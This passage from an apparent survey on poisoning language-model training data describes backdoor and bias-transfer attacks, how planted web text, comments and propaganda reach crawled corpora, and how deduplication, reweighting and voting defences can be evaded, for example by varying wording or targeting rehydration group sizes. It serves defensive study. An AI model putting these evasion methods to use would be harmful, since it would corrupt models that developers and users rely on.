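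That guarantee assumes that one fake can capture a model, which is far more pessimistic than the gibberish experiments suggest. If 250 fakes were divided evenly among three models, each would get about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in those experiments. An attacker could plant more, but would have to capture at least two of the models. Souly and colleagues did not test this defence. The developer would also have to pay to run three models, each trained on a third of the data.

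### When neither distance nor closeness marks the fakes

All the defences discussed so far, except voting, assume that some feature distinguishes the fakes from real data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data for which that assumption may fail. A model with a hidden bias writes short, ordinary-looking answers to general questions, and filters remove any answers that visibly show the bias. Another model trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the bias, even if the two models come from different developers.

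The attack survived all 11 data-level defences in the study, one of which was a control that removed a random tenth of the data. In tests on GPT-4.1 Mini with four biases, the model expressed the planted preference 60 percent of the time on average after the control. After activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE or an isolation forest, the averages ranged from 50 to 63 percent. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the average to about 33 percent.

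Most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples, so it is not surprising that the four outlier methods failed. The methods are designed to detect a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and those datasets had no clean majority for comparison. The tests can't show how well the methods would work if only a small share of the data were poisoned.

Draganov and colleagues provide better evidence that the individual answers carry very little signal. They trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean data and all four biases, which no real defender would have. It identified the right category about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Removing everything it flagged stopped one of the four attacks. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged less than 6 percent of the fakes, although the same kind of check caught every fake in several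 other attacks.

This attack needs a large share of the data. In one set of tests, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, so the percentage mattered more than the count. Someone who can plant only a few hundred web pages therefore couldn't carry out the attack, but a contractor who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could.

Checking the finished model worked better in simple cases. When Draganov and colleagues asked the biased models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged 30 percent of a clean model's answers. These questions were much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

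## Measurements of how planted text reaches web-scraped corpora

In those experiments, researchers added the fake documents directly to the training data. Someone who only publishes text on the web can't do that, and developers discard most of what they crawl before training begins. The number of fake documents that end up in the training data therefore depends on how many developers crawl and keep.

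### From web page to corpus

A crawler finds pages by following links and reading the site maps that websites publish. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new crawl about once a month. The archive stores each page's code as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts. Extraction software is then used to keep the main text and drop menus and other clutter.

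Developers next apply rule-based filters. For Dolma 3, an open corpus, these drop pages from blocklisted addresses and pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols or too much internal repetition. A language filter keeps pages that are probably English. A quality classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developer discards those below a threshold that depends on the topic. Developers also remove duplicates, sometimes have a language model rewrite the text, and finally decide how much of each source goes into the training mix.

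The quality classifier is the step that most resembles outlier downweighting. Developers usually train it to recognise text like Wikipedia or educational material, then remove or downweight pages that score badly. Once the classifier is trained, the attacker's pages don't change this standard, so a cluster can't cause masking by shifting it. But the classifier can't detect a cluster, because it scores each document separately and gives each of ten thousand copies of a page the same score as a single copy.

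### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could alter datasets that people already trusted. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's domain expires, its next owner can serve different images from the same addresses. Expired domains hosted between 0.3 and 6.5 percent of the images in the ten datasets studied. An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year.

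Carlini and colleagues bought a few of these domains, served no images from them, and counted the requests. They could have altered more than 800 downloads in six months. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

The researchers found no sign that anyone had done this in practice. In the CC3M dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and changed images, and it was serving advertisements. The search of LAION-400M was less thorough, because more than 4 million domains hosted changed images and they could examine only a few thousand.

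Six of the datasets now include cryptographic hashes, which let a user check that an image is exactly the one the maintainers collected. This check blocks substituted images but also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched exactly. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

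Developers train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records alone that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5 percent of English articles. The median across 35 other languages was 8.2 percent. They expect a real attack to achieve less, because Wikipedia limits and bans accounts that make many bad edits.

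"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that Wikimedia was told attackers could predict when a snapshot would copy a given article and edit it just beforehand. The paper proposes copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that moderators' corrections can be applied. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from about 50 to 90 percent.

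Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors. Common Crawl also matters far more by volume, supplying 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 compared with Wikipedia's 0.067 percent.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues measured how text that strangers post in web pages' comment sections can reach that larger part of the corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the probabilities that planted text passes each stage. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and, in their own copies, replaced existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the Dolma 3 tools. The page counts in the table are calculated from their percentages.

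| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,180 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,450 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,280 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 520 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 240 |

The last three stages together pass 5.5 percent, so the overall rate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. In earlier work, 250 documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor. To get that many into a corpus at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comments.

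The insertions were simulated, so they did not have to get past moderators, spam filters or login screens. In a separate count from the same crawl, only 23 percent of pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03 percent. The overall figure also comes from a single set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter or looser.

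Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. This comparison understates the possible reach, because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. If pages with comments pass the filters as often as other pages, planted comments could appear in about 2.4 percent of the finished documents. Reaching that share would require a comment on every available page, and planted text would make up a much smaller share of the words.

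The filters removed most of the planted comments, but they removed pages with the original comments about as often. Pages passed 5.5 percent of the time with planted comments and 7.2 percent of the time with their original ones, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. A few dozen words barely change the score of a whole page. Graf and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly, probably because it depends mostly on the host page. One page with a comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

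Advertisements failed as a way to get planted text into a web-scraped corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because 93 percent of the slots were empty until a browser ran the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text the crawler couldn't read. The little text the crawler captured came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

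### What rewriting removes

Rewriting scraped text is a more promising defence than filtering against some attacks. Graf and colleagues took pages that still contained planted text after filtering and used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |
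| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | answer 70.0%, trigger 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

At the first rate, about three of 250 gibberish documents would remain, far below the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. But the developer would have to train on the rewritten pages instead of the originals, because training on both would keep the fakes in the training data.

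Paraphrasing works here because gibberish looks strange, but it leaves a fluent false claim mostly intact. The triggers in these tests were also artificial strings. A trigger that looks like an ordinary file path, introduced in a plausible note about a software update, might survive paraphrasing much more often, but Graf and colleagues did not test one.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the largest known campaign that may be aimed at AI systems. Its roughly 150 websites repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It seems to have few human readers, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer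 than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

Researchers infer from this pattern that the intended readers are machines. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, calls that aim almost certain. It is still an inference, because low readership would also fit a propaganda contractor paid by volume.

The evidence that the articles reach crawls is much firmer. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier, but that is only 0.002 percent of the roughly 2 billion items in one monthly release. The network also has an indirect route into crawls, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles have cited its sites.

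DFRLab looked for propaganda in a trained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab tested older material. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the campaign's pages.

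DFRLab takes the second result as a sign that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model. That is true, but the model may also have trained on those pages without memorising them. The RT result shows that the model was trained on the text, but not that it would repeat the claim as fact when asked about laboratories in Ukraine.

### Training or live search?

Most chatbots now search the web while they answer, so they can repeat a planted page that never entered any training corpus. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through search, despite the post's title.

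The best-known evidence that the Pravda network affects chatbots has the same ambiguity. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in 34 percent of their responses, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), says the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", which means search results.

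In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while noting that the claim was disputed or unverified. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false.

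The citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, and see little sign of deliberate manipulation. But an attacker can fill a void on purpose, so both explanations could be true. Citations are also a poor test of whether a model was trained on Pravda text, since a chatbot cites what it has just retrieved. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to support it. The false claims in the other 17 could have come from training data, other websites or hallucination.

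The study is good evidence that Pravda propaganda was a small problem for people who used these chatbots in spring 2025, though it used only 13 prompts. It provides little evidence about the effects of training on Pravda pages, because Common Crawl held only 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024. Models on sale a few months later could have learned very little from that site through Common Crawl. Any effect of the 40,000 pages would have to appear in later models, which neither study covers.

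### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, one of two openly hostile campaigns that began in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links that lead AI crawlers to a practically endless supply of buggy code. Futurism reported that the organisers say on their website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The Register's account, quoted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, traces the idea to the finding that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model.

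That finding may not apply to Poison Fountain, because its unrelated bugs share no trigger and push the model in different directions. When the campaign started, Futurism noted that nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code. The campaign's effect on any trained model is also unknown.

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai (called r/poison in some reports) post false claims in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. The group had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to Gray (2026) in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*. Its best-known success came in June, when an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo contained the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the group and partly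 to the AI's poor handling of its sources.

This case also involved live search. *Incident 1644* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records that the summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and corrected the result. The group's posts may also be in training corpora, since AI companies value Reddit's conversations, but the rabies story is not evidence of that.

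### Clusters by source, wording and claim

The table shows the extent to which each campaign's texts share a source, wording or a claim. The entries are judgements based on the campaigns' published descriptions. A proper answer would require measuring distances between the documents.

| Planted text | Same source? | Same wording? | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the HALFLIFE tests | No, many unrelated sites | Often, unless the attacker varies them | Yes, within one campaign |
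| Pravda network | Yes, a group of related sites | Yes, reposted articles | Partly, with at least 207 false claims |
| Poison Fountain | One supplier, many host sites | Probably not | No, assorted bugs |
| r/poisonai | Mostly one Reddit group | Mostly not | Rarely, apart from stories such as the rabies one |

The Pravda articles are the most obvious cluster. *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, by Kurek, Huang and colleagues, describes lookalike websites whose content is often repetitive and low-quality. A quality filter might remove the worst of it, but much of the material began as professionally written news, and the filter doesn't check whether a report is true.

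In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus for documents from 306 domains linked to the network. They made up 30 documents per million in the part rated high quality and 2 per million in the part rated low quality. But he classed fewer than 3 percent of the matching documents in Common Crawl as propaganda. Most of the matches there were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the quality filter may simply have rated real journalism highly.

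An ordinary text filter could reject Poison Fountain's code for having too many symbols. If a developer collects code separately, symbols no longer set it apart, and a program with a subtle bug looks much like a correct one. Honest programmers publish plenty of bugs too. The posts on r/poisonai are absurd to a person. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* mentions one that said regulators had ruled vanilla soy lattes to be three-bean soup. But the vocabulary and grammar of that claim are normal, so a filter based on style is unlikely to reject it.

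A shared source is the easiest of these similarities to act on. A developer can exclude r/poisonai with one rule and the Pravda sites with a list, although NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains. Excluding planted comments by source would also discard the legitimate pages that host them. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts. Both measures depend on how the text got onto the page, so they would work even if the text looked entirely normal.

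Platforms can also use information that a corpus developer lacks, such as which accounts post together. Reddit told Gray that it looks for coordinated patterns of fake behaviour and that recent improvements to its systems had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. That figure covers all kinds of inauthentic content, and Reddit did not say how much fake content it missed.

### What outsiders cannot check

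Leading developers don't publish their corpora, so outsiders usually have to use Common Crawl as a substitute. It doesn't show which of its pages passed a company's filters, or which other pages the company collected with its own crawlers.

If a finished model can complete an article, that shows it trained on some copy of the text, but not which one. This matters for the Pravda network because almost everything it publishes also exists elsewhere. A model that repeats one of its claims may have learned it from RT, and would have done so even if the network had never existed. To measure the network's own contribution, someone would have to train a second model without its pages. For a large commercial model, only the developer has the data and computing power to do that.

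A backdoor would be even harder to observe than propaganda. Propaganda has to appear in ordinary answers to work, so outsiders can look for it. To find a backdoor, they would need the trigger, which the attacker has no reason to reveal. The lack of a confirmed backdoor in a commercial model is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one.

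## What deduplication and similarity-based weighting do to clustered fakes

Developers of language models already deduplicate their training data, which means grouping similar documents and keeping one from each group. They usually do this for reasons other than catching attackers. The web is full of mirrors, templates and reposted articles, and training on every copy wastes computing power and makes the model more likely to memorise. But deduplication, like FoolsGold in distributed training, targets items that are similar to each other, so it might catch the clusters that outlier downweighting misses.

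### How MinHash finds near-copies

A developer can easily find exact copies by reducing each document to a short number, called a hash, and comparing the hashes. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so near-copies need another method, usually MinHash, which dates from 1997. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes applying MinHash to FineWeb, an open English corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

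The developer breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity s of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A hash function then gives every run a number, and the developer records the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s, because each of their distinct runs is equally likely to have the smallest number and a fraction s of those runs occurs in both.

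Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions and sort the results into b = 14 bands of r = 8. Two documents match if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, so the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The chance of flagging two documents as duplicates is about 5 percent at a similarity of 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and 99 percent at 0.85. More hashes give a sharper cutoff. Deduplication for the RefinedWeb corpus used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which lowers the chance at 0.5 to 0.04 percent and leaves it at 76 percent at 0.75, but requires 9,000 hashes per document.

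If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C don't match. Penedo and colleagues then keep one randomly chosen document from each group.

### How many of 250 fakes remain

If an attacker publishes 250 near-identical documents, deduplication keeps one. Similarity-based weighting could instead keep all m documents in a group and give each a weight of 1/m, but the 250 copies would still count as one document in total. If the attacker writes 250 texts with little wording in common, they still count as 250 documents under either method.

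Between these extremes, the result depends on how much text the fakes share. Suppose they all contain the same passage, and each adds the same amount of its own text. The table gives the expected result with FineWeb's settings.

| Shared part of each fake | Similarity of any two fakes | Chance that a given pair matches | Fakes left out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.4 | 1% | about 220 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 5% | about 150 |
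| 75% | 0.6 | 21% | about 60 |
| 82% | 0.7 | 56% | about 10 |
| 86% | 0.75 | 77% | about 3 |
| 92% | 0.85 | 99% | 1 |

Large clusters fare worse than the pairwise figures suggest. At a similarity of 0.5, only one pair in twenty matches, but each fake can match any of 249 others, and about two fifths of the fakes end up in a group. In the gibberish experiments, the attack worked with 250 fakes but not with 100, so a shared passage that fills three quarters of each fake could make that attack fail.

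Attackers can evade deduplication by varying the wording of their fakes, which Graf and colleagues note is feasible on a large scale with language models. The 250 gibberish fakes already differed, because each began with a different genuine document and continued with different random tokens. They had little in common except the trigger, so MinHash would probably have kept them all. Hu and colleagues' declarations covered thousands of topics in 50 styles and would probably pass too. By contrast, each run with texts favouring Boeing or Pfizer used only 40 different ones, so if every copy had been a separate web page, removing exact copies would have left 40 documents in total. Graf and colleagues did not test so small a dose.

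How thoroughly developers compare their documents also matters. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers removed exact copies across the whole corpus but ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of it. If 250 near-copies fell into the parts at random, about 32 would survive, one in each part. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single process for the entire data mixture, which uses MinHash to find candidate duplicates and then usually checks them by edit distance. Its developers accept some false positives for speed.

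Deduplication can even help an attacker replace an honest document. Suppose the attacker publishes nine copies of a 1,000-word article, each with the same sentence altered. The original and the nine copies are similar enough to form one group. If the developer keeps one of the ten at random, there is a 90 percent chance that an altered copy replaces the original.

### Why planted comments escape

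Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to the filters in their study of planted comments, and it made no difference to how many survived. Sharing a short comment doesn't make two pages similar enough for deduplication to match them. If the same 38-word comment, about the average length in the study, is added to two unrelated 500-word pages, the pages share 34 of about 1,030 five-word runs, a similarity of 0.03. The chance that MinHash matches them is about one in 50 billion. For the similarity to reach 0.75, the comment would have to make up about 86 percent of each page.

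A search for repeated passages is better suited to this attack. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a method that finds identical stretches of at least 50 tokens anywhere in the corpus. The developer can cut these stretches, keep them but exclude them from the training loss, or drop any document made up mostly of them. *Olmo 3* also includes a search for repeated passages, mainly to remove boilerplate.

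An average comment is roughly 50 tokens long, right at the limit. The attacker could shorten it or change a word in the middle, much as they can add noise to repeated points. A developer who lowered the limit would start deleting quotations, addresses and stock phrases.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing snapshots of the same page from different crawls. The snapshots should be nearly identical, so any new user comment stands out, and the developer can treat the page as riskier. However, an old page with a lively, honest discussion would also look risky.

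### Comparing meaning instead of wording

*SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find "semantic duplicates", such as two texts that make the same point in different words. A trained network assigns each item an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar items. The method divides the items into thousands of clusters with k-means and compares all pairs within each cluster. Two items count as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. From each group of duplicates, the method keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre.

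That last rule does the reverse of outlier downweighting, because it keeps the most unusual member. *D4* (2023) describes SemDeDup as thinning the dense regions of the data, where an attacker would hide from an outlier filter.

Abbas and colleagues removed 37 percent of a set of 440 million captioned images with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Removing 50 percent lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union's flag. On text, the method saved about 15 percent of training and did better than earlier deduplication.

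SemDeDup could merge many differently worded claims that Boeing is better than Airbus, but it could also merge honest reviews of the two companies. It would not merge declarations spread over thousands of topics if the embedding mostly reflects topic. A planted comment barely changes the embedding of a long page, although some developers split pages into pieces and embed each piece separately. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) uses pieces of 512 tokens, and a planted comment would make up about a tenth of one.

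The similarity threshold is partly a matter of judgement. *SieveIVF* (2026), which speeds up the search in a data pipeline for Tencent's Hunyuan models, says the embedding model and threshold depend on the application. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that MinHash missed recrawled pages with small updates, and that a fixed threshold for similarity in meaning removed too much. It therefore adds up penalties for matches with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 1. This should work well against clustered fakes, since a fake with many fairly similar neighbours collects more penalties than one with a single neighbour. However, an honest article that many newspapers rewrote would also collect penalties.

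*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes FairDeDup, a version of SemDeDup designed to limit this harm, which gives priority to keeping examples of under-represented groups. The user has to name those groups in advance, so it can't protect one that nobody thought of.

### Reducing weight instead of deleting

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, keep every document and train less often on the common ones. They count sequences of four tokens across the corpus and use the counts to estimate how predictable each token is from the three before it. A document's "commonness" p is the geometric mean of these probabilities. They sort the documents by commonness into, for example, 20 equal groups and give each group a sampling weight proportional to

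(1/p)^T,

where T controls how strongly commonness matters.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on twelve tasks by 1.77 percentage points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens from a lightly deduplicated corpus. MinHash raised it by 0.6 points. Reweighting also helped on corpora that other developers had already carefully deduplicated.

It is a much weaker defence than a weight of 1/m. In the main experiments, the largest weight was only about ten times the smallest. Even if 250 copies of a fake all got the smallest weight, together they would count about as much as 25 documents with the largest weight.

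SoftDedup also gives unusual text more weight by design, so a fake made of random tokens could gain influence, depending on how the estimate treats sequences that occur only once. A developer who combined this method with outlier downweighting would reduce the weight of both very common and very unusual documents, but fakes in between would not be downweighted.

### Corpora that favour repeated text

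Research on repetition gives developers reasons to remove some copies, but not all copies. He et al. cite evidence that repetition at certain frequencies severely harms a model, and other evidence that some deliberate repetition is harmless or useful. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that duplicates can make training unstable and lead to overfitting.

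When Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. They had expected stricter deduplication to produce a better corpus. It deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest snapshots, and in one snapshot from 2013, the text they kept had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the text they removed, and was worse overall. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, while much junk appears only once.

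Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better results. The proposed explanation is that most of the benefit comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. A cluster of a few hundred fakes is far smaller than the groups that developers most want to remove.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately also keeps one copy of a page from every snapshot it appears in. Three planted pages that stayed online unchanged and appeared in all 96 snapshots would supply 288 copies. Few attackers could wait that long, because the snapshots span more than a decade, but a shorter campaign would still get several copies from each page.

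Other developers go further and treat repetition as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes "rehydration", in which the developers keep one document from each group of duplicates, record the group's size, and then repeat the document during training. It also discusses an earlier scheme that used fixed numbers of repeats.

| Size of the group | Repeats of the kept document |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
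| 5 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

Under that scheme, 250 near-copies would become one text repeated 8 times. If the attacker instead wrote 125 different texts and published each one twice, the model would train on 375 copies, compared with 250 without the scheme.

*FineWeb2* found that the most repeated documents were usually of low quality, so it based its weights on how often its quality filters rejected documents from groups of each size. Documents from groups of the size with the lowest rejection rate got 10 repeats, and those from groups of any size with an above-average rate got one. This protects against huge clusters of spam, but an attacker who knew the favoured size could aim for it. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also offers larger weights for larger groups, with a cap on very large ones because they suggest spam or boilerplate.

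### Few direct tests against poisoning

Very few studies have tested deduplication against an attack. Souly and colleagues left defences to future work. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which planted a backdoor during pretraining, checked its fakes with a quality classifier and a perplexity filter but not with deduplication. The classifier rated all of them low quality.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. It describes an attack on a database of images and text that a model searches while answering. In one version, the attacker added several identical images for each target question. Deleting exact copies left one image per question and greatly weakened the attack. In another version, the images differed slightly, and the same defence had no effect. These results match the arithmetic, but the test didn't involve training data or near-copy detection.

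*PoisonedParrot* (2025) tested a defence that flags training examples whose three-word sequences recur in suspicious ways, instead of looking for similar documents. The paper's attack makes a model reproduce a copyrighted text by scattering fragments of it over many training examples. Against the stronger versions of the attack, the defence removed more than 85 percent of the fakes and less than 20 percent of the clean examples. If those rates held for a corpus of 155 million documents, a developer might have to discard up to 31 million clean ones to remove about 210 of 250 fakes.

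Small tests can also understate how much deduplication removes. Penedo and colleagues simulated a corpus of 20 trillion tokens in which every document appeared 100 times. In a random sample of 1 billion tokens, almost every document appeared only once. The comment study used fewer than 200,000 pages, so it too would have contained few other copies of the same host pages. But the more basic reason the comments survived is that they were too short to make different pages look alike, and the sample size doesn't affect that.

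### Voting among separately trained models

All these methods depend on a measure of similarity that an attacker can try to evade. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the voting defence that Wang and colleagues point to, avoids this problem. It uses a hash of each training example to assign the example to one part of the data, and so to the model trained on that part.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that a fake can't move other examples between parts. Then, wherever the inserted examples lie, a vote of 600 to 400 among 1,000 models withstands 99 or 100 of them, depending on how the developer breaks ties.

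Exact copies have the same hash and fall into one part, so 250 of them can change only one vote. Near-copies have different hashes. If they scatter at random, 250 would reach about 221 of the 1,000 parts. In the worst case, that is more than enough to overturn a vote of 600 to 400. The developer could deduplicate first, but that would weaken the guarantee, because one inserted document could then cause honest documents to be removed from other parts.

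Levine and Feizi guaranteed the predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted or deleted images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, point out that such guarantees need no assumptions about the data or the type of model. They also consider it too pessimistic to assume that a single fake can control a whole model.

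In practice, the main drawback is lower accuracy. Wang and Feizi (2023) tested the method in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million small images from 1,000 classes and a black square as the backdoor trigger. They used narrower networks as the number of parts grew, which reduced total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9.

| Parts | Accuracy | Backdoor success, 32 fakes | Backdoor success, 384 fakes | Time to classify 50,000 images |
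|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 70% | 98% | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 54% | 98% | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 47% | 97% | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 23% | 97% | 78 seconds |

With 384 fakes, each of the 16 models still saw about 24, which was enough for the attack to work. The defence did better against a weaker trigger, a single black pixel, cutting the success rate of an attack with 1,281 fakes from 67 percent to 0.35 percent. Wang and Feizi found that the same percentage of fakes does less harm in a smaller dataset, which fits the evidence that the number of fakes matters more than their share.

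Text is harder to protect than labels because each token affects all the later ones. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to models that generate text. They divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, the guarantee covered changes to about 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data. The combined system chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

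Ghitu and Wicker also tested real attacks on preference data, with 10 percent of the examples poisoned and the data split into only 20 parts. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 49 percent of the time, and voting reduced this to 6 percent. These results cover only post-training. All the voters start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Protecting pretraining would mean pretraining each voter on its own share of the corpus.

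### Limits on each source

A simpler defence is to cap the number of documents taken from each website. This works regardless of wording or meaning, and it would restrict someone who publishes thousands of pages on one site. It does much less against an attacker with many sites. A cap of 1,000 documents per site would still admit up to 150,000 from the Pravda network's roughly 150 sites. It would hardly affect an attacker who scatters comments over hundreds of other people's websites, since they need only one page on each.

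Caps can also remove a lot of good text. Penedo and colleagues tried a related but stricter rule, keeping only one document per web address across all 96 snapshots. This removed 71.5 percent of the tokens, and models trained on the rest did worse. Small languages would suffer most from a cap per site. In 1,320 of the 1,868 language collections in *FineWeb2*, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A developer could exempt those sites, but any edits planted on them would then be exempt too.

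Voting can limit a site's influence without discarding its pages. If the developer assigns documents to parts by hashing the website's name, everything on one site goes to the same model. The Pravda sites could then change at most about 150 votes, however many articles they published. An attacker who planted comments on 250 unrelated sites could still reach up to 250 parts.
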